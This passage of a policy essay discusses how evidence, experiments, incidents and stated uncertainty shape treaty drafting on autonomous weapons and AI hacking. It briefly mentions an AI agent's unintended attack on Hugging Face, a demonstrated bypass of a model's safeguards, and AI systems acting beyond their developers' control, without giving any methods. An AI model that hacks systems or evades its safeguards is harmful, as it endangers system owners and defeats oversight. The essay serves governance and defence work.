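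Reports differ on what the members then agreed. ABC Color wrote that they would open formal negotiations. But the conference's president said some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described the agreement as a mandate "to elaborate within two years" (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026), and the text probably uses "elaborate". The expert group will draft an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding.

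This goes a little further than the previous mandate. In 2023, the members asked the group only for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), whereas they now want the instrument itself. The verb "elaborate" is not new, since the members had already agreed in 2021 to "elaborate" "possible measures".

The members decided by consensus in both cases, so the voting rule can't explain the difference by itself. Blinding lasers had limited military value, and their victims were easy to picture. Autonomy is useful in many weapons, and armies have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, according to The News' *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. Relations between the major powers were also much better in 1995, but two cases are too few to show how much that mattered.

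AI models that can hack look more like autonomous weapons than like blinding lasers, because they have many uses and governments want them. A narrower rule might have a better chance. Drafters could, for instance, prohibit companies from testing hacking agents with internet access, since developers would lose little that they want to keep.

### Experiments on officials

Experiments can show what would have happened if the experts had kept quiet, which historical cases can't. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues, reports two experiments with Brazilian local governments. In one, mayors and other officials could give up lottery tickets to learn the results of studies on early childhood programmes. Many did, and they changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. They valued large studies more than small ones.

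In the other experiment, the researchers invited randomly selected mayors to a short session about reminder letters, a cheap way to get more people to pay their taxes on time. More than a year later, attending had made a mayor's municipality 10 percentage points, or about a third, more likely to be sending such letters.

That is a large effect for one meeting, but the request was easy to grant. The policy was cheap, other governments had already tested it, and a mayor could adopt it without asking anyone. A Wassenaar drafter needs 41 other governments to agree, and nobody can test a control on a model that doesn't exist yet. The finding that officials want good evidence probably applies to drafters too, but the 10-point effect almost certainly doesn't.

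In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied how officials interpret evidence. At workshops run by development banks, they asked participants how well they expected an aid programme to work, showed them results, and asked again. Participants changed their minds more when the results were better than expected than when the results were worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

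Drafters might therefore take a shaky forecast too literally, or discount it because it is bad news. The second is less of a worry, because aid officials presumably hope that aid programmes work, whereas an export licensing officer may have no particular hopes for AI.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The experiment in Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012) is closer to treaty-making because nobody could solve the problem alone. Students in groups of ten could each buy up to 20 chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. If a group bought at least 150 chips, it avoided a disaster; otherwise, every member lost €15. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6, and most groups reached 150.

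In another version, players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200. Cooperation collapsed, and the groups almost always suffered the loss. Within that range, each extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Leaving aside a small bonus that chips paid to everyone:

value of one more chip to its buyer = 0.01 × €15 = €0.15

value to the group = 10 × €0.15 = €1.50

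Buying a €1 chip helped the group but left the buyer worse off. When everyone knew the threshold was 150, however, a player who withheld the chip that would have taken the group from 149 to 150 would save €1 and lose €15. Uncertainty about the size of the loss reduced cooperation much less than uncertainty about the threshold did. In a follow-up published in 2014, groups often cooperated again once the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough.

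The players were students who could not sign a contract or punish anyone who broke a promise, whereas governments can threaten trade restrictions. The game also fits AI hacking poorly, because the damage would probably rise gradually as models improve. It better fits proposals to stop companies from building AI that humans can't control, where there may be a point of no return that nobody can locate. If the result holds for governments, research on where that point lies would help negotiators more than more arguments about how bad it would be to pass it.

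### What incidents do that forecasts do not

Officials who act on a forecast have to trust somebody's reasoning. After an incident, they can ask who was harmed and why nobody warned them, while other governments ask the same questions.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only after Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, states adopted a convention requiring countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect others. They could move so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before. Similarly, Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to advance legislation in the United States, partly because earthquake scientists and engineers were organised and had proposals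 ready.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In July, delegates at the UN's cyber talks were still describing AI as a tool for human attackers. The Associated Press reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI on 23 September, four weeks after OpenAI and METR published their accounts of the Hugging Face attack. The White House accord followed six days after the briefing, and in October Britain announced its work on responding to such incidents.

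The accord's promise on unintended hacking closely matches what happened at Hugging Face, so the incident probably shaped it, though the drafting history isn't public. The Security Council briefing brought the subject to all five permanent members but created no obligations.

Governments that opposed binding international rules continued to oppose them. In October, the United States told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the UN was not the right place to debate military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik. In November, the ICRC called for urgent rules on autonomous weapons because AI systems were proving able to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them, ABC Color reports. The United States and Russia still refused to commit to a binding text.

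A demonstration can sometimes persuade governments to act without an incident. Amazon's bypass of Fable's safeguards was enough to make the Commerce Department restrict Anthropic's models in June, though the department didn't need any other government to agree.

Outsiders can't choose when an incident will happen, but they can have a draft text ready. After the Hugging Face incident, the obvious candidate is a short provision, modelled on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, that creates a duty to notify a country's government when an AI agent attacks a system there.

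### Choosing the evidence

A test of a model's abilities is most persuasive when it includes a comparison. Amazon's demonstration looked less alarming once Anthropic reported that weaker models could do the same things. A group that brings a test result to drafters should also run the test on older models and on ones that anyone can download, because a sceptical official may otherwise do so.

Incident reports should give dates and counts, and should separate what investigators saw from what they inferred, as METR's account of Hugging Face did. An official can then rely on the counts without accepting the whole interpretation.

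Scenario exercises can reveal gaps in procedure, such as a British official not knowing whom to call if an AI agent in California is attacking a hospital in Leeds, but they are poor evidence that the event is likely. In the Dark Winter exercise of June 2001, former senior American officials acted out the response to a smallpox attack. The exercise was often cited in later debates about vaccine stocks. Critics objected that the organisers had assumed each early patient would infect ten others, more than in many real outbreaks. Anyone running an exercise on AI should say which assumptions the outcome depends on, and preferably run it again with milder ones.

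### Stating the uncertainty

In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, meant about a 65% chance. When he asked colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Treaty drafters have even more room to misunderstand such phrases because they work in several languages.

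A 2020 study by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduced people's trust in a figure only slightly, and by less than a vague verbal warning did. The study tested members of the public rather than officials, but it offers some reassurance to people who fear that a range will make them look unsure. A submission on AI hacking could give AISI's February estimate of the doubling time with its range, and add in the same sentence that newer models have since exceeded the trend, so that drafters can judge how far to rely on the number.

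### Keeping dangerous detail out

Public warnings about a threat can draw attackers' attention to it. In a 1999 memo, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A public paper that stresses how cheaply a particular model can break into hospital networks carries the same risk.

Officials seldom need to know the method for creating a threat to take it seriously. In 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier altered a bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic were arguing about the danger months before the journal *Science* printed his methods in 2012. The Dutch government made him apply for an export licence before sending the paper to the journal, and then granted it.

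A research group can give drafters the result of a hacking test and let a government institute such as AISI check the exploits and transcripts privately. The group should report any new flaw to the software's maker before discussing it with diplomats. Sending an unpublished exploit method to a foreign ministry might need an export licence.

### Exaggeration and money

In 1976, American health officials feared a deadly flu pandemic after a soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came, and officials halted the programme after some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the decision for the government in 1978, criticised experts for being too confident in theories built on thin evidence and found that nobody had planned when to reconsider. Vaccinating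 people might still have been a reasonable gamble, but without a planned review, officials kept defending the programme long after the evidence had weakened.

Someone proposing a control on AI models can avoid this by naming the evidence that would change their mind. For instance, they could suggest that the control expire after three years unless new tests show the listed models still give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. This would also make it easier for a doubtful government to agree.

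A financial interest reduces trust even in good work. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funder. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for the trial as when the government had, and they trusted even well-designed trials less when a company had funded them. Officials may treat AI companies similarly.

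Altman and Amodei know more about their models than almost anyone else who could have briefed the Security Council, but their companies could also gain from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Independent groups have less to gain, although few have no ties to the companies. METR, for example, disclosed that it used OpenAI's models free of charge. Delegates will probably trust a group's findings more if its report discloses such ties on the first page than if they learn of them from a rival government.
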